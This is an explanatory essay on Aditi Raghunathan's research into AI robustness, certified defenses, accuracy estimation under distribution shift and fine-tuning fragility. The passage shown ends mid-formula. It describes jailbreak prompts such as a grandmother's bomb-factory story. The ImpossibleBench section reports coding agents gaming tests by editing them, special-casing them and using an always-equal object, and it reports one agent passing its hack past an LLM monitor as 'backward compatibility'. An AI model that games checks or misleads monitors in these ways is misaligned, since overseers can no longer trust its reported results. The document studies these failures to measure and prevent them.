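# Aditi Raghunathan on reliability and robustness as AI safety problems

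## What does Aditi Raghunathan mean by reliability, and why count it as safety?

Aditi Raghunathan is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies why AI models fail outside the conditions they were trained and tested in. She earned her first degree at IIT Madras in 2016 and her doctorate at Stanford in 2021, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. According to *Aditi Raghunathan*, a short biography from the TWIML AI Podcast, she wants to find the root causes of failures in frontier models, the most capable current systems, and to improve their "reliability and safety". The connection between the two isn't obvious, because reliability sounds like quality control, while much AI safety research is about what goals a powerful system might have rather than how often it makes mistakes.

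### How a model learns, and where it breaks

Developers build a system such as ChatGPT in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large and varied body of data. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it more briefly on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its skills or behavior. In a 2023 interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Raghunathan explained that a pretrained model may lack properties its developers want and may produce harmful content, so they fine-tune it on carefully collected examples of the behavior they prefer.

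Standard machine learning assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data, meaning roughly the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. Distribution shift is any departure from that, and it can happen without anyone attacking the system. For example, a self-driving car trained mostly on sunny days has to drive in snow, or a medical model trained at some hospitals is used at another, where the equipment or the patients differ slightly, and its predictions get worse. Raghunathan said the usual remedy for the car is to collect images of snowy days and fine-tune on them. She hoped that models that handle both text and images would let developers edit summer scenes into winter ones instead.

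An adversarial example is an input designed to cause the same sort of failure. Small stickers can make a car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a few misspelled words can get a message past a toxicity filter. For chatbots, the equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model reveal what its makers trained it to withhold. Raghunathan's example is a user who poses as a grandmother telling a bedtime story about her years in a bomb factory.

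A little notation separates the two cases. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, $y$ for the right answer, and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Ordinary training makes the average loss small over the training distribution $P$. Robustness to distribution shift requires the average to stay small over some other distribution $Q$ as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

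Against an attacker the average is no longer the right quantity, because the attacker picks the worst alteration $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of permitted ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

Neither formula has a definite meaning until someone specifies $Q$ or $\Delta$. A model that reads signs correctly when they have stickers on them may still fail in snow, and a chatbot that refuses the grandmother prompt may still comply with a harmful request written as a poem. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it lists the conditions it covers, and its value depends on which conditions those are.

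### One part of something larger

Raghunathan's own definition is close to the first formula. In the 2023 interview, she defined robustness as good performance on test examples that come from a different distribution than the training data. Asked how this applied to large general-purpose models, she explained that a developer can't conclude that a language model has learned the facts just because it answers some questions correctly, since its answer can change when someone rewords a question slightly.

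Raghunathan called such failures robustness failures, and robustness "a very particular aspect of reliability". Reliability also covers getting facts right, not amplifying biases and not generating toxic content. But she called the distinctions "blurry" and said that some of the core technical questions are common to all of these problems.

Robustness differs from the other items on that list. It concerns whether performance holds up when conditions change, whatever that performance is, while the other items help define a good output. A chatbot that answered correctly under every rewording but insulted the user each time would be robust but still unreliable in Raghunathan's sense.

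Much of the interview is about correction, which Raghunathan's definition doesn't mention. She pointed out that people don't begin by solving every task perfectly. They improve with occasional feedback, and they pick up new skills without forgetting what they learned as children. Fine-tuning is the nearest thing AI models have, and she described it as both a feature and a bug. Without it nobody could correct a model, but models tend to specialize too much in the narrow new data and lose abilities they had gained from the broad old data. She said her long-term agenda is to adapt models continually, with active feedback. It seems fair to read this as part of what she wants from a reliable system, though that inference goes beyond her definition. Such a system may have faults, as long as its makers can fix them without breaking something else.

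### From guarantees to root causes

The language used to describe Raghunathan's goals has changed over the years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, introduced her as a doctoral student who wanted to make machine learning "provably reliable and fair, especially in the presence of adversaries". In her field, "provably" meant having a mathematical proof that no alteration to an input within a stated limit can change the model's answer. She still had that ambition in 2022, when she became a fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* describes her project's goal as systems "guaranteed to work on a wide range of conditions", without unexpected errors or harmful biases. Under attack, their performance would decline gradually instead of collapsing.

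That is a very large promise, and the wording is the funder's, not Raghunathan's. She gave no such guarantee in her interview answers a year later. She spoke of good performance, and said she was "currently investigating" how to fine-tune large models without damaging what they could already do.

By September 2025, when she appeared on the TWIML AI Podcast's *Is It Time to Rethink LLM Pre-Training?* (2025), Raghunathan was discussing large language models and how pretraining, their first stage of training, affects them. The topics included "catastrophic overtraining", in which more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, and designs that would let developers remove chosen information later. An earlier biography, ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, had described her goal as making machine learning "more reliable and robust"; the podcast's description used "reliability and safety". Her research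 group, recruiting students for 2025–26, gave its goal as reliable, aligned and trustworthy AI, where "aligned" means that a system's aims match what people intend. The group's listed interests included improving pretraining so that later safety training would work better, and reducing security holes in the code that AI agents write.

In Schmidt Sciences' profile *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?* (2025), Raghunathan returns to the problem of correcting models. She says that models do impressive things but also fail a lot, that they find and exploit "shortcuts" to complete tasks, and that "currently we do not have a very good way of actually updating these models". The profile's description of systems that "fail transparently rather than unexpectedly" is the writer's wording, and it would be unwise to rely on it, since the same page wrongly lists her field of study as "Astrophysics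 & Space".

Raghunathan's most recent statement on reliability, and one of her most direct, is the first-person abstract for a talk she gave at two universities in April 2026. It appears in both Princeton University's *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale* (2026) and MIT EECS's *Principled Methods for Reliable AI at Scale*. She writes that making large pretrained models reliable in practice "remains an open challenge", and that the way to meet it is to understand and manipulate how data and the course of training shape a model's behavior. She proposes to estimate a model's accuracy in new conditions without labeled data, and argues that repairs applied after training fail. She closes by discussing models that act as agents over long periods and take part in high-stakes decisions.

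So the stated goal has shifted from proving something about the finished model to understanding how the model came to be as it is. The scope has widened too. A third of the 2026 talk is about creativity, the ability to make the kind of far-sighted leap that scientific discovery needs. Creativity is worth studying, but it is hard to see why a model that lacks originality is *unreliable*, and a term that covers most of what is wrong with language models explains less about any one fault. The biographies now use the word "safety", but that proves little by itself, since researchers and funders both describe themselves in whatever terms are current. Schmidt Sciences has filed this one fellowship under "AI safety and security" in the interview, under "Assurance" on her fellow page, and under AI that is "useful, safe and earns public trust" in another version of that page. An argument that connects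 reliability to safety would be a better reason to take the word seriously.

### Guardrails are trained behavior too

Reliability is partly a safety problem in the traditional engineering sense. A car that misreads a stop sign can kill someone, and a medical model that makes errors at a new hospital can harm patients.

The other part concerns guardrails, the refusals and filters that keep a model from, say, helping to make a bomb. In the 2023 interview, Raghunathan gives the pieces of the following argument but does not quite put them together. A pretrained model can produce harmful content, so developers fine-tune it on examples to discourage this. The model therefore learns to refuse from a limited set of cases, much as models learn to recognize street signs, and learned behavior is least dependable on inputs unlike the training examples. If those examples were mostly blunt requests for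 bomb instructions, the model may not refuse a request for a bedtime story about a bomb factory. Jailbreaks and errors on reworded factual questions are then the same kind of failure, with different consequences. Raghunathan makes this last connection herself when the interviewer asks for examples of the need for robustness, listing jailbreaks along with the stickers, the typos and the hospitals.

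The fine-tuning "bug" may also matter for safety. If narrow training can erode abilities a model gained earlier, it might also erode the model's habit of refusing harmful requests, even when the person training it has no bad intent. Raghunathan did not say this in the interview, and it follows only if a model retains refusals in much the same way as its other abilities, which experiments would need to test.

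Developers can put a separate filter in front of a model instead of relying on the model's own behavior, but the filter is usually a trained model too. One of Raghunathan's four examples is such a filter, which typos defeat. Restrictions that involve no learning work better. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot be persuaded to use one, even under distribution shift.

The argument gives a reason to expect that guardrails will sometimes fail, and to look for failures with unusual phrasings and after further training, but it also leaves open how often they will fail. Developers may put far more work into refusals than into trivia, and refusals may be more reliable as a result.

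Raghunathan may have gone further on the podcast and said that many guardrails are brittle and that better ones are hard to build without a better understanding of the systems. This would fit the emphasis on root causes in her biography and in the 2026 abstract. But the remark comes from an automated summary of the episode, also titled *Is It Time to Rethink LLM Pre-Training?* (2025), which is weak evidence of what she said. The summary garbles several names, and TWIML's own episode page does not include the remark.

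### Reliable, with the wrong aim

Even if all of this succeeds, a critic can still say that reliability is not alignment, because a model can do the wrong thing dependably. Recruitment is one of the applications for which Raghunathan wants dependable systems. An employer might train a model to predict which applicants its managers would have hired in the past, and the model might predict this equally well in every city, cope with oddly worded résumés and be impossible to game. If the managers had poor judgment, the model would reproduce it everywhere. Each improvement in robustness would make the outcome a little worse, since frequent breakdowns would at least have drawn attention to the flawed system. The worry is greater with a capable agent, because one that pursued a harmful goal competently under all conditions would be more dangerous than one that became confused outside the lab.

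The gap is that both formulas above take $y$, the right answer, as given, and somebody has to supply it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats that as a separate task, under the heading "Defining the system's purpose". The heading is in a chapter on developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, so the document's organizers evidently regarded purpose as one component of reliability in a broad sense.

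Raghunathan's broad sense of reliability also partly answers the critic. It includes bias and harmful output, so the recruitment model counts as unreliable if the managers' bad judgment took the form of prejudice. Her group works on reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. The "shortcuts" she complained of in the 2025 profile are similar. In both cases, training rewarded something other than what people wanted, which is the critic's subject on a small scale. And if developers could correct models as dependably as she would like, they could repair a wrong aim once they had noticed it.

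The weak point is noticing faults, because checking for known faults doesn't reveal unknown ones. A model that behaved well in every test because doing so served some other end would score very well, both under distribution shift and under attack, until it began to misbehave. Raghunathan's interview, quoted remarks and talk abstracts don't explain how a developer would detect this. Her group's goal includes the word "aligned", but only reward hacking, among its listed research interests, comes close to the question of what a model is aiming at. The critic is right about this, but the objection is much stronger against the claim that reliability is all of safety than against the claim that it is part of safety.

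Her view of how serious the danger is remains unknown. In those same interviews and abstracts, she takes no position on human extinction, when very advanced AI will arrive, regulation or a pause in development, and the podcast's published topics include none of these. In July 2025, she sat on a panel about reasoning models, goal-directed behavior and their effects on AI safety with Anca Dragan, David Duvenaud and Siva Reddy. The panel was part of the *AI Safety Social* at ICML, a machine learning conference. The event notice names the Center for AI Safety as host but doesn't report what the panelists said, and her taking part doesn't show what she believes.

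Open Philanthropy, which has funded her work, has been more explicit than she has about its connection to AI safety. It gave Berkeley $87,829 for her postdoctoral research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and later gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 over three years for research she leads on adversarial examples. It classified both grants under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. This is good evidence of what the foundation hoped the work would do, but it doesn't show how likely Raghunathan thinks a catastrophe is.

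## Why did the work move from mathematical guarantees to measuring large models?

In the 2010s, defenses against adversarial examples rarely lasted. Researchers would train an image classifier to withstand the known attacks, and then someone would publish a stronger attack that broke it. As a doctoral student, Raghunathan tried to end this cycle by proving that no attack of a certain kind could succeed, including attacks nobody had invented yet. Most of her recent papers instead measure how large models behave and look for the causes.

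### What a certificate proves

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the score for some case is 0.5. An attacker may move each input up or down by at most 0.1. The most damaging choice is to lower the first input, raise the second and lower the third, each by the full amount. The score then falls by

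$$0.1\times(2+1+0.5)=0.35$$

That leaves a score of 0.15, so the answer is still "yes". This calculation is a certificate because it proves that no permitted alteration can change the answer, without testing each one. If the limit were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the score could fall by 0.525, which is enough to change the answer to "no".

A neural network is harder, because its hidden units switch on and off as the inputs change, and so the effective weight of each input changes too. One shortcut is to measure these weights only at the original input. But training can make a network insensitive at exactly that point and very sensitive right beside it, and several earlier defenses had failed this way. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, instead bounded the sensitivity over the whole region an attacker could reach. Let $g(x)$ be the wrong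 answer's score minus the right answer's, so that an attack succeeds when $g$ is positive. If no input moves by more than $\epsilon$, then for any altered input $\tilde{x}$

$$g(\tilde{x})\le g(x)+\epsilon\max_{z}\|\nabla g(z)\|_1$$

Here $z$ ranges over all permitted inputs, and $\|\nabla g(z)\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the effective weights at $z$, like the sum $2+1+0.5$ above.

Nobody can compute that maximum efficiently, so the paper overestimates it, for a network with two layers of weights. It treats each hidden unit as a dial that can stand anywhere between off (0) and fully on (1), and lets the attacker set every dial separately, even in combinations that no real input would produce. If $W$ holds the first layer's weights and $v$ the difference between the second layer's weights for the two answers, the attacker's best result is

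$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\;t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$$

where $s$ lists the dial settings and $t$ the directions in which the inputs move. This is still too hard to solve exactly. It resembles MAXCUT, a famous problem about splitting a network into two groups, which has a well-known approximation called semidefinite relaxation, and the authors borrowed it.

The first step is to rescale $s$ and combine it with $t$ and the number 1 in a single vector $y$. The quantity to maximize then depends only on products of pairs of entries in $y$, which together form the matrix $yy^\top$. The relaxation replaces $yy^\top$ with any matrix $P$ that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. This allows every original $yy^\top$, but also many matrices that can't be written this way. Maximizing over this larger set is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. The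 result can't be smaller than the original maximum, so the bound may overstate what an attack can do but never understates it. If the bound on $g$ is below zero, no attack within the limit can work.

Raghunathan and her coauthors could also train a network to make its own bound smaller. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their network misread 4.2% of unaltered test images. The certificate proved that no attack could raise the error above 35% if it changed each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white. A strong attack raised the error to about 16%, so the true worst case was between 16% and 35%.

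Training for the certificate was essential. A network of the same design trained on attacks resisted them better, with 11% error, but the certificate could prove little about it. J. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had meanwhile developed a rival certificate based on linear programs. On a network trained for it, their method guaranteed at most 26% error, while the semidefinite method could guarantee only at most 93%. On Raghunathan's network, their method could guarantee only at most 99%. Neither network was nearly that fragile, so a weak certificate can result from a weak proof as easily as from a weak network.

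### What the proofs leave out

One limit of the guarantees was network size. The network in the 2018 paper had 500 hidden units and classified small grayscale images of digits. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), extended the method beyond two layers and certified a moderately large MNIST network at the same 0.1 limit. But Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that this kind of bound is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explained why it is usually too pessimistic for several. Other methods handled depth better. Kolter and Wong certified a four-layer network at under 6% error, but it too only classified digits and was far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

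The other limit is how the guarantees measure the size of a change. Raghunathan and colleagues called a cap on pixel changes a "proxy" for changes too small to notice, but it is a crude one. A handwritten 7 moved two pixels to the left is still a 7, yet some of its pixels change from black to white, far beyond a limit of 0.1. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, and snow changes nearly all of them. Changes to text are even harder to measure. Counting changed words doesn't help, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it.

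This seems to be the more serious of the two problems. Faster computers and better proofs might solve the problem of size, but a proof also needs an exact description of what the attacker may do, and nobody can specify all the ways to ask a chatbot for bomb instructions. A smaller problem is that a certificate for a new, unlabeled image shows only that the answer is stable under small changes, not that it is correct.

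### A gradual move, without a stated reason

Raghunathan does not give these limits, or anything else, as a reason for the move in her published abstracts or on her homepage. She comes closest in the abstract of her doctoral thesis, *Adversarially robust machine learning with guarantees* (2021), where she wrote that "critical computational and statistical roadblocks" had limited progress on adversarial examples. But she presented them as problems the thesis addresses, and she still wanted models "guaranteed to work well across a wide range of inputs".

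Her interests were already widening. In an April 2021 talk, *Rethinking the Role of Data in Robust Machine Learning* (2021), she discussed attacks together with spurious correlations, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of an image. She said naively adding training data could worsen both problems, while unlabeled data, used well, could help a great deal. That November she was still speaking about worst cases, in a Simons Institute talk, *Worst-Case Robustness in Machine Learning* (2021).

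Raghunathan's publication record roughly follows this shift. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 67 papers under her name. Those on semidefinite certificates date from 2018 and 2020, papers on natural distribution shift become common from 2021, and by 2025 most are about language models. The language of guarantees still appeared in her 2022 fellowship profile from Schmidt Sciences, after the certificate papers had stopped. By 2025, the results she highlighted on her homepage included new frameworks for evaluating distribution shifts and the safety of AI agents.

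Any explanation for the move is an inference, but the most likely one is that the failures people cared about had come to involve models too large to certify and changes too varied to define. But she also started a faculty job in those years, with new students and co-authors, and much of machine learning turned to large pretrained models. We can't tell from a list of papers how much each of these contributed.

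Raghunathan kept using simplified settings after the move to large models. In her 2025 ICML workshop talk, *Beyond benchmarks*, she defended "spherical cows", a physicists' joke about simplifying a problem until it is barely recognizable. In her abstract, she argues that benchmarks can't easily capture messy qualities such as creativity or adaptability to new domains, and that small, carefully constructed settings can expose blind spots that benchmarks miss. The linear classifier served a similar purpose in 2018, because it was simple enough to solve exactly before she and her coauthors attempted a network. The obvious objection is that a toy setting shows only that a failure is possible, not that it is common. In her main example, catastrophic overtraining, the group began with stylized models and then checked the effect on real ones.

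### Predicting accuracy without labels

A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't show how accurate a model will be under distribution shift. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, wants to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own patients, preferably without paying doctors to label thousands of scans first.

*Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper that Raghunathan co-wrote, had found that when researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall close to a straight line. Anyone who knows the line can use a model's accuracy on familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the new data. But finding the line requires labels for the new data, and the hospital doesn't have them.

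Baek, Jiang, Raghunathan and colleagues found a way around this in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). They measured how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. Whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and height.

The method follows directly. A developer takes at least three models and measures how often each pair agrees on the old data and on the new. The developer then converts the percentages to a probit scale, which gives the number of standard deviations on a bell curve that corresponds to each percentage, because the points lie straighter that way. Here is an invented example, with the probit values in brackets:

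| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B agree | 84.1% (1.00) | 69.1% (0.50) |
| Models A and C agree | 89.4% (1.25) | 75.8% (0.70) |
| Models B and C agree | 93.3% (1.50) | 81.6% (0.90) |
| Model A is correct | 90.0% (1.28) | unknown |

The three agreement points lie on a line with slope 0.8 and intercept −0.3. Applying this line to model A's known accuracy of 90% gives $0.8\times1.28-0.3=0.724$, which converts back to about 77%. The hospital can therefore predict this drop without labeling any data. A refined version of the method also adjusts each model's estimate using its agreement with the others.

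The paper's introduction gives an average error of 2 percentage points or less where the lines hold, which is nearly right. The refined method's error was 1.1 points on one remake of the CIFAR-10 image collection, 1.3 on satellite images and 2.1 on a remake of ImageNet, but 3.9 on another remake of CIFAR-10. Developers don't need a large collection of models either, since versions saved during a single training run gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two of the tests.

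Later work applied the method to foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers fine-tune for many tasks. Copies of one such model can be too alike for their agreement to be informative. For *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), the group got enough variety by starting the final layer from different random values and by mixing several base models. Language models trained on different bodies of text still fell on one line in question answering. On images, the errors in predicted accuracy ranged from 2% of the true accuracy on a CIFAR-10 remake to 15% on corrupted ImageNet pictures, even after the group had left out the corruptions where agreement was poorly correlated.

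The method fails when there is no line. One such case is a collection of cancer tissue images from different hospitals, where the refined method's estimates were off by 5.5 points. This failure is awkward because a model moving between hospitals is one of Raghunathan's standard examples of the problem. On wildlife photographs the estimates were off by 5.0 points, slightly worse than using the models' average confidence. In both cases the agreement points were scattered too, which would have warned a developer that the method might fail. Rival methods offer no such check.

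But the warning is only a pattern researchers have observed. Baek and colleagues found the matching lines only in neural networks, not in older methods such as random forests, and they wrote that there was no prior reason to expect them. They also studied shifts that weren't designed to fool a model. An attacker who led every model to the same wrong answer would leave agreement high and accuracy low. The method is therefore an easy way to estimate accuracy under ordinary changes in conditions, but it doesn't protect against a deliberate attacker, as certificates were meant to.

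### Tests that no honest program can pass

Estimating accuracy makes sense only if a correct answer is easy to recognize. Developers usually judge a coding agent by running tests on its code, which makes reward hacking possible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tries to measure reward hacking reliably, which is difficult because a hacked pass normally looks the same as a legitimate one.

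They solved this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took programming puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and real bug fixes from another benchmark, SWE-bench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that had required $f(2)=4$ might now require $f(2)=5$. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both. For the bug fixes, they discarded any altered test that the original, correct fix could still pass. The final set had 349 bug fixes and 103 puzzles, each in both versions. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but they were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

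GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Cheating was much rarer on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off version. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All eight models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

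The models differed more in their methods than in their totals. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted the test's calls and returned a different answer on the second one. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory checks could both pass.

In *EvilGenie*, a competing benchmark, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object that many of these hacks only correct a faulty test, which is "arguably desirable behavior" even if it breaks the instructions. This is a fair point about the edited tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, reversed a wrong check and left a comment explaining why. But the objection doesn't apply to hacks that pass tests with an object that equals everything. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had similar totals on the conflicting tasks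 but often behaved differently, so the totals are a poor way to rank them.

Even an edit that fixes a faulty test can be a problem if the developer doesn't find out about it. Faulty tests are common, so coding agents will encounter them in ordinary work, and developers need the agents to report them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an audit of 138 hard SWE-bench tasks in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

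The rates also don't measure how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly. In *EvilGenie*, where most problems have honest solutions, GPT-5 hard-coded the expected answers on 0.7% of 145 clear problems, but on four of nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or were wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks that they could complete honestly and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Models can also cheat when the tests aren't impossible. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an independent evaluator, that models such as o3 had cheated in its RE-Bench evaluation, including by replacing the function that tells the time to manipulate the scoring.

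*ImpossibleBench* compares conditions well. On the conflicting puzzles, changing the prompt from "pass all tests" to an instruction to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting bug fixes, a similar change of wording only reduced it from 66% to 54%, but giving the model a formal way to hand the task back to a person reduced it to 9%. That option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but somewhat reduced honest performance. Such sensitivity to wording is itself a robustness problem, and a cheating rate measured under one prompt is tied to that prompt, just as a certificate is tied to one value of $\epsilon$.

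Zhong and colleagues also used language models to read the agents' transcripts and flag the cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the bug fixes. In one case the task was to replace outdated setting names, and a faulty test required the old name to take precedence whenever both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

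## Why can further training make a model fragile?

In a 2023 interview with Schmidt Sciences, Raghunathan called fine-tuning both a feature and a bug. She had already helped explain one version of the bug in image classifiers, which can lose earlier abilities when they are fine-tuned. Her group has since found other versions in language models.

### A bad start for the output layer

A pretrained image model turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe it. To use the model for a new task, developers add an output layer, or head, which weighs the features to produce an answer. They can then train only the head (linear probing) or the whole network (full fine-tuning).

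*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten tests of distribution shift. In one test, models trained to recognize objects in sketches had to recognize them in photographs, clip art and paintings. On familiar kinds of images, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On the shifted images, full fine-tuning averaged 59%, against 66% for linear probing.

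The trouble comes from the head, which starts with random or zero weights. Here is an invented example. Suppose the right answer is always $2x_1+2x_2$, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, $x_1+x_2$, so the head only has to learn to double it. Unfortunately, $x_2$ is zero in every training case for the new task. If $v$ is the head's weight and $b$ the feature's weight on $x_1$, the model's answer is

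$$v\,(b\,x_1+x_2)$$

and it fits the training data whenever $vb=2$. Linear probing keeps $b$ at 1, so $v$ becomes 2 and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning starts from $v=0$ and changes both numbers at once. With very small steps, it stops at about $v=1.25$ and $b=1.6$. The model now gets every training case right, but for $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ it answers 1.25 instead of 2. The weight on $x_2$ never changed, because no training case involved $x_2$, and it no longer matches the rest. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

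The remedy is to train the head first and then the whole model. In the example, $v$ already equals 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left to correct and the parameters don't change. Other researchers had used this method before, but not to make models robust. Across the ten tests, it averaged 86% on familiar images, about 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning, and 69% on shifted ones, about 10 points better.

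Stopping the training early did not help much. Even when the researchers used the shifted images to choose the best stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged only 61%, compared with 67% for linear probing. Most of that gap comes from the sketch test and two difficult variants of ImageNet. On the two tests whose images closely resembled the training data, full fine-tuning did better.

Chat models normally keep their original output layer during fine-tuning, so a randomly initialized output layer can't be what damages them. If they become fragile too, there must be another cause.

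### More pretraining, worse results

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that further pretraining can itself make a model fragile. They mainly studied OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers, including Raghunathan, fine-tuned several of these on Anthropic-HH, a collection of dialogues meant to make an assistant helpful and harmless.

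The checkpoints with more pretraining were always better before fine-tuning, but not afterwards. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance on these tests matched that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

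"Catastrophic overtraining" is a strong name for a loss of two or three percent, but it echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the established term for a network losing old skills as it learns new ones. The result also depended on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill but also made the model lose more of its older abilities.

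The OLMo comparison has a flaw, which Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as pretraining goes on. The later checkpoints had therefore seen more text and had also trained at a lower learning rate, and either difference could have made them more fragile. To separate the two, the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

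They then added random noise to each model's parameters and measured how much worse it predicted ordinary web text. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens. This is the most informative of their experiments because adding noise involves no new training data. The damage can't come from bad examples or from a conflict between old and new tasks, so the model itself must have become more sensitive to change. At first, the benefits of more pretraining outweighed this added sensitivity, so models still predicted text better after noise was added. Beyond some number of tokens, further pretraining made the predictions of the noisy models worse.

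Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. In practice, developers choose the rate that works best for the new task, and that sometimes solved the problem. But even with the best rate for each of six tasks, long pretraining harmed general text prediction in four and performance on the new task itself in two. Lower rates reduced the damage, but the model could learn less of the new task.

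A simple linear network shows why sensitivity might grow. Such a network learns features one at a time, strongest first. Suppose it has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, and someone adds noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to each parameter after pretraining. Learning one more feature of strength $\sigma$ then changes the expected error by roughly

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma-\sigma^2$$

The $\sigma^2$ term is the error that the new feature removes, and the other term is the error added because the noise now disturbs this feature too. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1, so learning it reduces the total error. A feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so learning it increases the total error. Late pretraining consists of learning such weak features.

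The paper proves a similar result for fine-tuning. If the new task is different enough from the old one, and nothing limits how far the parameters move, longer pretraining will eventually do harm. The proof covers only linear networks with unlimited training time, so experiments are needed to show whether a real language model reaches that point before its developers stop training it.

### Is it the tokens or the learning rate?

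Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of this fragility to the learning rate. They estimated the "sharpness" of several models, which is how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change slightly. Two of the models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were especially useful because their developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and reduced it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even though the models were training on more text, and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

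This is hard to explain if only the number of tokens matters. But Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it is a correlation, and that proving a cause would require retraining part of a model with a different schedule.

Raghunathan's group had done something close to that with much smaller models. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and varied how long the final reduction lasted. Spending 20% of training on the reduction produced the best base model, but the shortest reduction they tried, 5%, produced the model that forgot the least when learning a new task. Because they set the schedule themselves, this is better evidence that the schedule causes some of the fragility.

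This doesn't rule out the number of pretraining tokens as a cause, however. All of Springer and colleagues' small models finished training at a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The best reading of the three papers is that long pretraining and a long final reduction in the learning rate both contribute, and that nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a large model.

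The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at several rates, and compared them at points where they fitted the new data equally well. The models fine-tuned at lower rates had kept more of their general ability. The researchers advise using the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gets acceptable results, and reducing the learning rate after pretraining rather than during it.

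### Training for a flatter valley

Watts and colleagues also tried to remove the sensitivity directly. If fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by $\Delta$, the resulting increase in its error on the original data is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

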